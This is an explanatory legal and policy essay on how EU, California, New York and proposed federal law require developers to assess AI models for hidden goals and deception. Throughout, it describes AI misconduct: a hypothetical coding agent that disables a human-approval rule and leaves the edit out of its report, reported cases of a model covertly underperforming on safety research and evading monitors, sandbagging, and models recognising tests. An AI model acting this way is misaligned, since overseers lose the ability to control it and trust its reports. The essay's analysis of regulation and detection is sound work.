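# Legal duties to assess AI systems for hidden goals and deception

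## What covert misalignment is and why it is hard to assess

An AI system is covertly misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer did not intend and behaves in ways that hide this from the people responsible for it. The main worry is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists misalignment among the factors that make loss of control more likely. It also reports that experts disagree widely and that some find the severe scenarios implausible.

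Governments have nevertheless begun to legislate. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. It names loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. California and New York have also passed laws on frontier models.

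An AI model can have aims that nobody gave it, because developers train modern models rather than writing them line by line. In training, the model produces outputs, a scoring process rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The resulting model does whatever scored well, which may differ from what the developer intended. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody could have told during training that the agent had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites this as a case of right outputs for the wrong reasons.

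An "aim" in this sense is a tendency for the system's actions to converge on some result across many situations. The term does not imply that the system is conscious or intends anything by its actions.

### A coding agent that passes its tests

Suppose a developer called Larkfield builds a coding agent, a model that can read a company's software, edit it and run commands. Before release, Larkfield gives the agent 400 test tasks in which the quickest way to finish involves something the user has prohibited. The agent obeys the prohibition in all 400. Larkfield's engineers use it for two months, and then the company starts selling it.

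An engineer at a payments firm asks an AI agent to speed up slow software releases and tells it to leave the access controls alone. The agent speeds up the releases, but it also edits a rule so that its own changes no longer need a person's approval. Its summary for the engineer lists eleven other edits but leaves this one out. An auditor finds the edit five weeks later.

The agent appears to have made an unauthorised change and concealed it, but the same facts fit at least four explanations, only some of which involve deception.

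It may have been an honest mistake, in which the agent treated the approval rule as one more setting in a file of build settings and the summary left out all single-line edits. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) reports a real case similar to the first part of this explanation. An OpenAI agent switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, because it took the order to cover monitoring notifications as well.

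Or the agent disobeyed openly. It identified the rule as an access control, changed it anyway because it could not otherwise make the releases fast enough, and recorded this in the full change log, which the engineer never opened. This is misalignment, because the agent put speed above an instruction, but the agent hid nothing. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of incidents that users had posted online, separates the two elements for this reason, labelling misalignment without covertness "scheming-related" and reserving "scheming" for misalignment that is also covert.

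An agent may also deceive because training rewarded it for doing so. Suppose Larkfield's graders gave full marks for finished tasks with tidy summaries and deducted marks whenever a summary admitted to a broken rule. The graders wanted fewer broken rules, but an agent can score just as well by admitting to fewer. If training pushes it that way, it will habitually leave out awkward edits, with no purpose beyond the task. A recent episode at OpenAI may be an example. In autumn 2026 the company reported that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had been underperforming on safety research tasks without telling the researchers. The business outlet Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI also discovered a grading tool that favoured covert refusal over open refusal, and that the company found no evidence of deliberate sabotage aimed at deceiving users.

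The most alarming explanation is a lasting hidden objective, an aim that shapes the agent's behaviour but that the agent does not disclose when asked or tested. Suppose training has left Larkfield's agent with a tendency to avoid human review of its work. On this explanation, it removed the approval rule because the rule stood in the way, and it left the edit out of the summary because the engineer would have reversed it. It would do something similar by other means next month on an unrelated job for another customer. This is scheming in the narrower sense, meaning covert misalignment in which the system deceives to achieve its aim. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the word for covert misalignment in general, while the guide for human annotators in *SchemeArena* (2026) requires a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power, plus deliberate hiding.

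Learned concealment and a hidden objective are not sharply distinct. An agent that seeks high scores in general, and hides rule-breaking whenever doing so raises its scores, has something like a lasting objective, even though careless grading produced it.

There is little evidence that would satisfy a sceptic that real models have hidden objectives of this kind. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated the case for strategic deception "weakly plausible". They questioned whether the experiments showed goal-directed deception or patterns produced by artificial prompts. The review covered models from mid-2025 or earlier, so its rating is a poor guide to those now on sale. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) cautions that the claim that AI systems scheme combines several claims: that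 a system has goals that diverge from human ones, that it tends to pursue them on its own, and that it uses subterfuge because it has recognised the divergence. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

A regulator has reason to care about all four explanations, because each leaves the payments firm equally exposed, with nobody checking the agent's edits for five weeks. But the regulator should want different things examined for each explanation. For honest mistakes, an assessor can count errors over many realistic tasks. Open disobedience leaves a record, so the assessor can read the logs to see whether the agent follows instructions when they get in its way. For learned concealment, the assessor has to go back to the training process to find out what the graders rewarded and whether the agent's summaries match what it did.

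A hidden objective is harder to assess because an agent that has one may behave well wherever it detects scrutiny. The assessor has to look for the same tendency in unrelated tasks, watch the agent in real use, and examine the model with methods that do not rely on what it reports about itself. A wrong diagnosis can also make the problem worse. Larkfield might train the agent against the omissions it has caught, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that penalising such behaviour can produce models whose outputs evade monitoring instead.

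### Capability, propensity and the limits of observation

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. Larkfield's agent has the capability to find an approval rule, disable it and write a misleading summary, as most good coding agents probably do. Its propensity is how often, and in what circumstances, it would actually do this. Evaluators measure capability by pushing the model to do its utmost, which is called elicitation. They have to avoid pushing it when they measure propensity, because a model that deceives after being told to pursue a goal at all costs has mostly shown that it can deceive.

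Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming on a test to make a capability look weaker than it is. In some experiments, models have scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. If Larkfield's agent sandbagged a test of its ability to bypass review systems, Larkfield might conclude that light safeguards were enough. Weak elicitation can also produce a low score, and nobody can tell the two causes apart from the score alone.

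Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model can recognize a test when simulated tools return inconsistent answers, data looks artificial, or obstacles seem too conveniently placed. Infobae reports that OpenAI has found its models get better at spotting these signs with each generation, so an environment realistic enough for one model may look staged to the next.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers read it, usually with the help of automated monitors, because it often shows why a model did something. If the agent's chain of thought had contained a line about keeping the engineer from noticing the edit, that would have ruled out an honest mistake. The absence of such a line is less conclusive. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less likely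 than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own company, whether or not it ever releases the model. Larkfield's agent worked on the company's software, possibly including the software that tests the agent, for two months before any customer saw it. A duty that begins at release would not cover those months. Internal use may also be when a developer first learns what its tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that earlier evaluations had not found, and how the company suspended access as a result.

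### What a risk-assessment duty normally requires

Risk assessment in law follows a fairly standard sequence, as in the European Code. As CSET describes it, the developer first identifies the risks and writes scenarios of how each could come about. For Larkfield, one scenario would be an agent with editing rights that removes a safeguard and hides the removal. The developer considers the model's capabilities, its propensities, and its surroundings, such as how closely people supervise it.

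The developer then analyses each scenario, using evidence from model tests, the research literature, incident records and interviews to estimate how probable and how severe it is. It compares the estimate with a criterion it set beforehand. For example, Larkfield might have committed not to release an agent that makes unreported changes to safeguards in more than one task in ten thousand. Setting the number early matters because a company with a launch date has a strong incentive to judge whatever risk it finds acceptable. The developer still chooses the level under the Code, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no established way to validate that choice before release.

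If the risk is too high, the developer mitigates it and assesses again, and can do so before knowing what the model's aims are. Uuk and colleagues distinguish alignment, where a system pursues the objectives its developer intends, from control, which sufficient safety measures might achieve even if the system is misaligned. Larkfield could require a person to approve any edit to an approval rule, which would help under all four explanations.

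Finally, the developer documents the work, including its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. This documentation may take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### When the test itself changes the behaviour

A steel beam can be tested in a laboratory before use because it bends under load there much as it would in a bridge. Tests of AI models rely on a similar assumption. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes it as the silent assumption that behaviour under test conditions is a reliable proxy for behaviour in deployment.

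If the agent's only fault is an occasional misreading, Larkfield's 400 clean runs are good evidence that the fault is rare, provided the tasks resemble real ones. But an agent that has a hidden objective and can recognise a test would also have passed all 400. Larkfield therefore cannot tell from these results, or from another 4,000 tests of the same kind, whether it has built a safe agent or a dangerous one.

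Recognising a test does not always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, whether or not the description was correct. Six models from one company are a small sample, and the tests were only approximately matched to real cases. Still, a test result may err in either direction, and an assessor who does not know which cannot correct for the error by adding a safety margin.

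A developer may know no more than anyone else about whether its model has hidden goals. Regulators are used to companies that know more than they do, and the gap is wide in AI. Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests, but they do not publish much of this. A duty to disclose can narrow that gap, but it cannot reveal hidden goals that the developer has not detected.

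In the technical document it published with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", a passage quoted by the news outlet Transformer. Later problems with safety research tasks support this to some extent. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account that in most of the affected sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Researchers noticed because their work kept stalling. Several of the specialists he quotes doubt that the underperformance was strategic, and think the model had learned to avoid anything resembling a forbidden task. They may well be right, but OpenAI's monitoring missed the behaviour whatever its cause.

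### Deception by the model and deception by the company

Larkfield's report to a regulator could mislead in different ways. If its engineers saw the agent hide edits during the two months of internal use and the company left this out, Larkfield deceived the regulator, which raises familiar legal questions about who knew what and when. If Larkfield instead reported its 400 clean runs in good faith, but the agent had recognised the tests, the report leaves a false impression even though every sentence in it is true and no person lied. It is also possible that nobody at Larkfield read the logs from internal use, which would have shown the problem.

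The law can address all of these only through the company. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that AI systems are not currently legal actors with duties of their own, and that human-centred concepts such as intent may not suit them. A court can ask whether Larkfield's managers intended to mislead, but that question has no settled meaning when asked about the agent. An assessor does better to establish what the agent did, what it reported, and whether the mismatch recurs.

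Evidence about the agent is in action logs, training records and repeated trials, while evidence about the company is in emails, minutes and the recollections of staff. An investigator who proves that the agent concealed the edit has not yet shown that anyone at Larkfield knew.

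## Which models and developers the law covers

The law can act only on companies, so a regulator must first establish whether a company owes any duty for a particular model. As of December 2026, developers of the most capable models owe such duties under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect in January 2027. Members of Congress have introduced comparable bills, but none has passed.

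Most of these measures rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure of 10^25. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why legislators like to use compute. A developer can estimate it before training, so it knows early whether the rules will apply, and the figure is fairly easy to verify afterwards. The paper also warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Compute is an even weaker proxy for covert misalignment, since a very large model may have no hidden goals.

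### The European Union

The AI Act applies its strictest model rules to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer may try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold because of its capabilities or impact. The Institute for Law & AI's paper notes that the criteria include benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. The Act has no revenue test. A developer based outside Europe has the same duties once it places its model on the EU market.

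These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models put on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to evaluate its model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may arise from the model's development, release or use. The article does not mention loss of control, but one of the Act's recitals refers to unintended problems of control and alignment with human intent. Recitals are explanatory passages that guide interpretation but impose no duties.

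The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice explicitly requires signatories to always assess loss of control. A developer that has not signed must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show by other means that it does. It could argue that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind, but it would have trouble defending an assessment that never considered this risk.

### California

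California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

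Only large frontier developers must report on their risk assessments. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but a smaller developer's report need only cover basic matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

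That phrase comes close to describing covert misalignment, but the Act applies it only to risks of very large harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. These include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Larkfield's coding agent, which removed an approval rule at a payments firm and left the edit out of its summary, caused no harm on that scale. Larkfield would have to treat the episode as a catastrophic risk only if it could foresee the same tendency leading to harm that severe.

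The revenue test also leaves out laboratories with billions of dollars of investment but almost no sales. Such a laboratory can train a model with well over 10^26 operations without counting as a large frontier developer. It would have to report incidents and publish the basic report on release, but it would not have to produce a framework or a summary of risk assessments.

### New York and Illinois

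New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different from California's law but now resembles it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

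The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate wholly or partly in New York, even if the company has its headquarters elsewhere. Qualifying research at accredited New York colleges is exempt. Large developers must publish a safety framework, register with the state and submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries. It also advises developers to write a coverage memorandum recording their compute assumptions, affiliates' revenue, connections to New York and any exceptions they rely on. That advice is sensible for a developer near the threshold, because most of the facts that decide coverage are in its own records.

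Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois law's requirements as similar to California's, with independent audits added.

### Federal bills and the threat of preemption

S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is the federal bill that deals most directly with deception. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 29 September 2025, and Congress has not enacted it. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which expressly include loss of control and scheming. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts)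 on request. No one could release a covered system without complying.

Under the bill, the government would test the models, whereas the state laws largely let developers decide how to assess their own. The department would have 90 days to establish the programme, but the bill does not specify which tests it must run or what result would count as safe. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, but they could still release it if it did badly.

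A second bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is closer to the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but defines a large developer partly by spending. Over the preceding 36 months, the developer must have had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That would cover some well-funded companies with low sales that California's test misses. Large developers would have to publish a framework and, according to the sponsors' summary, report catastrophic risk arising from their models, including from internal use. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

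As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also preempt, or override, some state law. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent verification or incident reporting. The word "new" suggests that existing laws might survive, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

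Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she released an outline that would keep state laws stricter than the federal one and override only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of November that she had not published the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte has not accepted the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. Democrats will control both houses from January, which probably helps her version.

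The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a statute. Its December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement in which it argues that federal rules already override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). It is unclear whether a court will rule on these questions before Congress legislates, so a developer preparing for January should plan on the state laws applying as written.

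### Models used only inside the company

Larkfield's engineers used the coding agent for two months before its release. Some models never go on sale, and a developer may keep its most capable model in-house to speed up its research.

The AI Act handles this situation poorly because its duties depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market. Once a developer does, Article 55 extends to risks from the model's development, so the assessment of Larkfield's agent should take account of those two months. If the model stays in-house, the duty may never arise. A recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is arguable whether this exclusion covers a model that writes or checks the software a company sells. A developer with no such product has a fairly strong case that the Act imposes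 no duty on it.

California's law applies to internal use. Large developers must give the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Because the wording is "any assessment", the provision applies only once a developer has an assessment and does not require it to carry one out.

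The framework comes closest to such an order, because Larkfield must describe in it how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, and must then follow that description. If Larkfield commits in its framework to an assessment before any model may edit company code, it has to carry out that assessment and summarise the result. If it commits to one only when its safety team finds cause for concern, and the team finds none, Larkfield has nothing to summarise and has probably broken no rule. Larkfield would breach the Act if its framework left out internal use altogether, but it can otherwise decide how often and how thoroughly to assess that risk.

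The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law in stronger terms. It says the law requires companies to address the risk that their models circumvent oversight and to send the state periodic assessments. But a regulator who receives no summary for a quarter cannot conclude from the statute alone that the developer has broken the law.

The weakness follows from how the legislature designed SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and substituted confidential summaries to the state. More generally, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. This approach has some merit while assessment methods are immature, because a statute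 that prescribed particular tests might entrench bad ones. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient".

The objection is especially strong for covert misalignment, because a developer is unlikely to find concealed behaviour without looking for it, and under SB 53 a developer that assesses its models less has less to report. A legislature could correct this without prescribing any test by requiring an assessment before extensive internal use and at fixed intervals afterwards. New York's quarterly deadlines limit a developer's freedom to choose its own schedule, but they apply to summaries and do not by themselves require an assessment.

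S. 2938's duty to participate applies to companies that develop a covered system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", including those that have taken steps to begin training one, whether or not they release it. The bill's ban on deployment applies only to release, because the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. The department could therefore ask to test an internal model, but it could not use the ban to stop the developer from using that model in-house. A company might also argue that a model for its own staff is not for use in interstate commerce, and the bill does not settle the point.

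### Capable models below the threshold

A compute threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. They can also use knowledge distillation, in which a large model or its outputs help train a smaller one. The smaller model may take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train and still do nearly everything the larger one does.

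California's legislators considered this problem before SB 53. An earlier bill, SB 1047, at one stage extended coverage to any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The Assembly dropped that test after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's paper. It also narrowed coverage by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway.

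New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final version uses California's definition of covered models, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports, and no longer has a separate test for distilled models.

SB 53's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the Act's definitions, but it cannot change them itself. The criteria it must weigh include simplicity, how early coverage can be determined, and whether outsiders can verify it. All of these favour a compute figure over a judgement about capability.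 The federal bills are no more adaptable. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, and S. 2938 would require Congress to approve any new definition.

Europe's power to designate models by capability is the best existing answer, but a developer learns a model's capabilities only by testing it, and a model that sandbags will look weaker than it is. Such a model could fall outside a law meant to detect sandbagging. A compute threshold avoids this problem because the developer knows the figure from its own records before training ends, and nothing the model does in a test can change it. A legislature would be wise to keep the compute threshold and add a capability test that can only bring more models under the law.

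### Three models from one developer

Suppose Larkfield had revenues of $900 million last year and sells its products in California and the EU. It has trained three models that perform equally well on coding tasks. The first is a coding agent now on sale, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The second took 5 × 10^26 operations, and Larkfield uses it only internally, to review the first agent's training code. The third is a cheaper agent, also on sale, which Larkfield trained from scratch on the first agent's outputs using 4 × 10^25 operations.

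| Model | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | S. 2938, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on sale, 3 × 10^26 | Larkfield must assess systemic risks, and loss of control by name if it has signed the Code | The framework applies, and the release report must summarise risk assessments | Larkfield may not release the agent unless it takes part in federal testing |
| Internal model, 5 × 10^26 | Uncertain, and depends on whether the model's work is essential to a product | The framework applies, and the state receives a summary of any internal-use assessment | Larkfield must probably take part in testing, but the release ban has no effect |
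| Cheaper agent on sale, 4 × 10^25 | Larkfield owes the same duties as for the first agent | No duty to assess | No duty to assess |

The internal model is the hardest case in Europe. The Commission could argue that the model's work is essential to a product because it reviews the training code of an agent that customers buy. Larkfield would reply that its engineers could review the code themselves, though more slowly. If the model did only basic research, Larkfield would have the stronger argument.

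Whether SB 53 covers the cheaper agent depends on how Larkfield made it. The Act counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or material modification. If Larkfield had instead pruned and retrained the first agent, the compute from the first agent's training would count, and the cheaper agent would be a frontier model too. The Act does not mention compute used to generate training data, so a model trained from scratch on another model's outputs appears to fall outside it. European law would cover the cheaper agent by presumption, and the Commission could still have designated it if Larkfield had used only 8 × 10^24 operations.

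Larkfield could therefore withdraw its original agent and sell only the cheaper one. Its California customers would get an equally capable product, which might leave awkward edits out of its summaries just as the original does, but Larkfield would no longer have to give the state a risk assessment for the agent it sells.

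## How to define covert misalignment in a statute

Once a law covers a model, the developer needs to know what to look for. Legislators have not agreed on a definition of covert misalignment, but three existing texts come close to one. The federal bill S. 2938 defines "scheming behavior" and a "loss-of-control scenario". California's SB 53 includes deception by a model among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. The European Code of Practice lists tendencies and abilities that developers must consider when assessing a model.

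How precise the definitions need to be depends on their purpose. S. 2938's definitions determine what a federal testing programme collects data on, so a vague phrase does limited damage. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an event that meets the definition after discovering it, so the developer has to be able to tell whether the 15 days have started.

### The wording of the three texts

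The U.S. Congress bill S. 2938 defines scheming as behaviour by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators". Its two examples are hiding "its true capabilities and objectives" and trying to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. Read literally, the "and" limits the first example to systems that hide both, though a court would probably accept either because the examples are only illustrative. The second example leaves it unclear whether openly attacking a shutdown mechanism counts as deception.

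The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is much wider. A system meets it by disobeying its instructions or programming, deviating from rules, altering safety constraints without authorisation, operating beyond its intended scope, pursuing unintended goals, or subverting oversight or shutdown. The final item covers a system that otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". A court might apply this phrase to the whole list, but grammatically it applies only to the final item. Larkfield's agent met the definition when it edited the approval rule at the payments firm. A customer-service bot that replied in French after its operator told it to use English would also meet it.

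The bill also defines artificial intelligence as technology that works towards "human-defined objectives", which is awkward in a law about objectives that no human defined. A developer would struggle to use this wording to escape the bill, since people would also have given its model some objectives. SB 53's phrase, "explicit or implicit objectives", avoids the problem.

The deception clause in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The other three kinds of critical safety incident all require actual harm, so only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. The harm requirement comes partly from late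 amendments, which narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Act also refers to loss of control but does not define it.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists possible sources of risk instead of defining a type of incident. The capabilities it lists include deceiving people, evading human oversight and knowing when an evaluation is under way. The propensities include "misalignment with human intent", a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, harmful resistance to having goals modified, and collusion with other AI systems. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and names deception as one possible cause.

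These lists are not exhaustive. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Code calls for a purposive interpretation, one guided by the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A developer that has signed the Code could not ignore a worrying tendency just because the lists omit it. But the lists are little help in deciding whether a particular event qualifies.

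### Choices the drafter has to make

A definition has to identify whom the system misleads. SB 53's clause protects only the frontier developer, so a lie to a customer, an outside evaluator or the state does not count. This is odd, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer "or user". S. 2938 protects designers and operators but defines neither word. The engineer at the payments firm was probably an operator of Larkfield's agent, but a member of the public who asks a chatbot for advice probably isn't an operator. The bill also specifies human designers and operators, so if a model fooled only an automated monitor, a company could argue that it deceived no human. A drafter should cover the monitor expressly, because the people behind it depend on it.

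The drafter must also decide what conduct counts. Deception can take the form of a false statement, an omission, an edited log or a deliberately poor test result. The phrase "deceptive techniques" in SB 53 suggests active trickery, and Larkfield could argue that leaving one edit out of a summary is not a technique. "Hiding", the word in S. 2938, covers omissions more clearly. SB 53 also requires the model to be subverting controls or monitoring, so a model that only lies about its mistakes may fall outside the clause.

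Purpose is harder to define. Both American texts rely on the word "to", as in behaviour "to deceive" and techniques "to subvert". In ordinary English, "to" can describe an aim or just a function, as when a fence is there to keep sheep in. Neither text makes clear which sense applies. The Code largely avoids the question by referring to tendencies.

Drafters must also decide whether behaviour in tests counts. S. 2938 has no exclusion for tests, which makes sense for a testing programme. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception in question. This exclusion has a reasonable purpose, because without it a developer that deliberately tempts its models to deceive would have to report any deception it found and might stop looking. But the exclusion does not apply if a model deceives its developer during, for example, a test of its knowledge of biology. It is also unclear whether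 a training exercise counts as an evaluation. The Code treats tests as a main source of evidence and requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise deception during them, such as sandbagging.

SB 53 and S. 2938 differ most on severity. S. 2938 sets no minimum severity, so even a trivial lie to an operator counts as scheming. SB 53's minimum is very high and hard to apply. The developer must judge whether the deception shows a material increase in a material risk that the model will materially contribute to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring the increase, and LawAI objects that a developer cannot make this judgement with confidence.

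California may change the clause. Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control. LawAI proposes that developers report whenever a model circumvents their controls, whether or not harm results. This rule would be much easier to apply, and because it does not require deception, it would also cover a model that openly broke out of a test environment. It might miss sandbagging, though, because a model that fails a test on purpose has not obviously circumvented a control.

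### Six cases under the three texts

Suppose the following cases all involve Larkfield's coding agent, and all three texts cover the agent. For the S. 2938 column, suppose also that Congress has enacted the bill.

| Case | S. 2938 | SB 53's deception clause | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deliberately fails a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks | Scheming, because the agent hides a capability | Arguable, and depends on whether the test is "monitoring" and how severe the risk is | Relevant, and the Code mentions sandbagging by name |
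| The agent breaks a software build and deletes the error from Larkfield's logs | Scheming, however small the error | Outside the clause unless the deletion shows increased catastrophic risk | Relevant as evidence of a tendency to deceive |
| The agent tells a customer's engineer that it ran checks it skipped, while Larkfield's own records are accurate | Scheming if the engineer is an "operator" | Outside the clause | Relevant as evidence of a tendency to deceive |
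| Evaluators give the agent a chance to disable a monitor and lie about it, and the agent does both | Scheming | Outside the clause because of the exclusion for tests | Relevant as evidence of capability, and perhaps of propensity |
| The agent declines a job and says so | Not scheming, but possibly loss of control | Outside the clause | Mostly irrelevant, unless the agent is resisting a change to its goals |
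| Researchers find a hidden objective that the agent has not acted on | Probably neither scheming nor loss of control | Outside the clause | Relevant as misalignment with human intent |

S. 2938 defines a loss-of-control scenario too broadly. It puts a deleted error message in the same category as an attempt to prevent shutdown. Worse, it also covers open refusals that the designer intended. Suppose Larkfield trains its agent to decline requests for malware, and a customer asks for some. When the agent refuses, it follows its designer's programming but disobeys its operator's instruction. The bill covers behaviour contrary to the "instruction or programming by human designers or operators", so this working safeguard would count as a loss-of-control scenario. The broad definition does little harm in a programme that gathers data, but a state that copied the wording into a reporting law would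 receive many useless reports.

The bill may still miss the hidden objective, arguably the most worrying of the six cases. Scheming requires "behavior", and the relevant part of the loss-of-control definition requires the system to pursue an unintended goal. If Larkfield had asked the agent about its aims and received a false answer, the bill would probably cover that, but if nobody had asked, the agent probably would not have done anything the bill covers.

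SB 53 covers too little. Sandbagging is the most likely of the six to qualify. The exclusion does not apply, because the test was designed to elicit skill at cyberattacks, not deception. Larkfield could argue that a capability test is not part of its controls or monitoring, but that argument would be weak if its framework made safeguards depend on the score. Larkfield would still have to decide whether the hidden skill materially increased catastrophic risk. Such an increase is plausible for a model that can attack a power grid, but much less so for one that can bypass a company's code review.

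SB 53 is right to leave out many minor cases, because the state does not need an urgent report of every misleading log entry. It also excludes results from elicitation tests, however serious the results are. That is harder to defend, because these tests may give the earliest warning. Larkfield might have to include such a result in its published summary of risk assessments, but only if its framework made the test part of the assessment.

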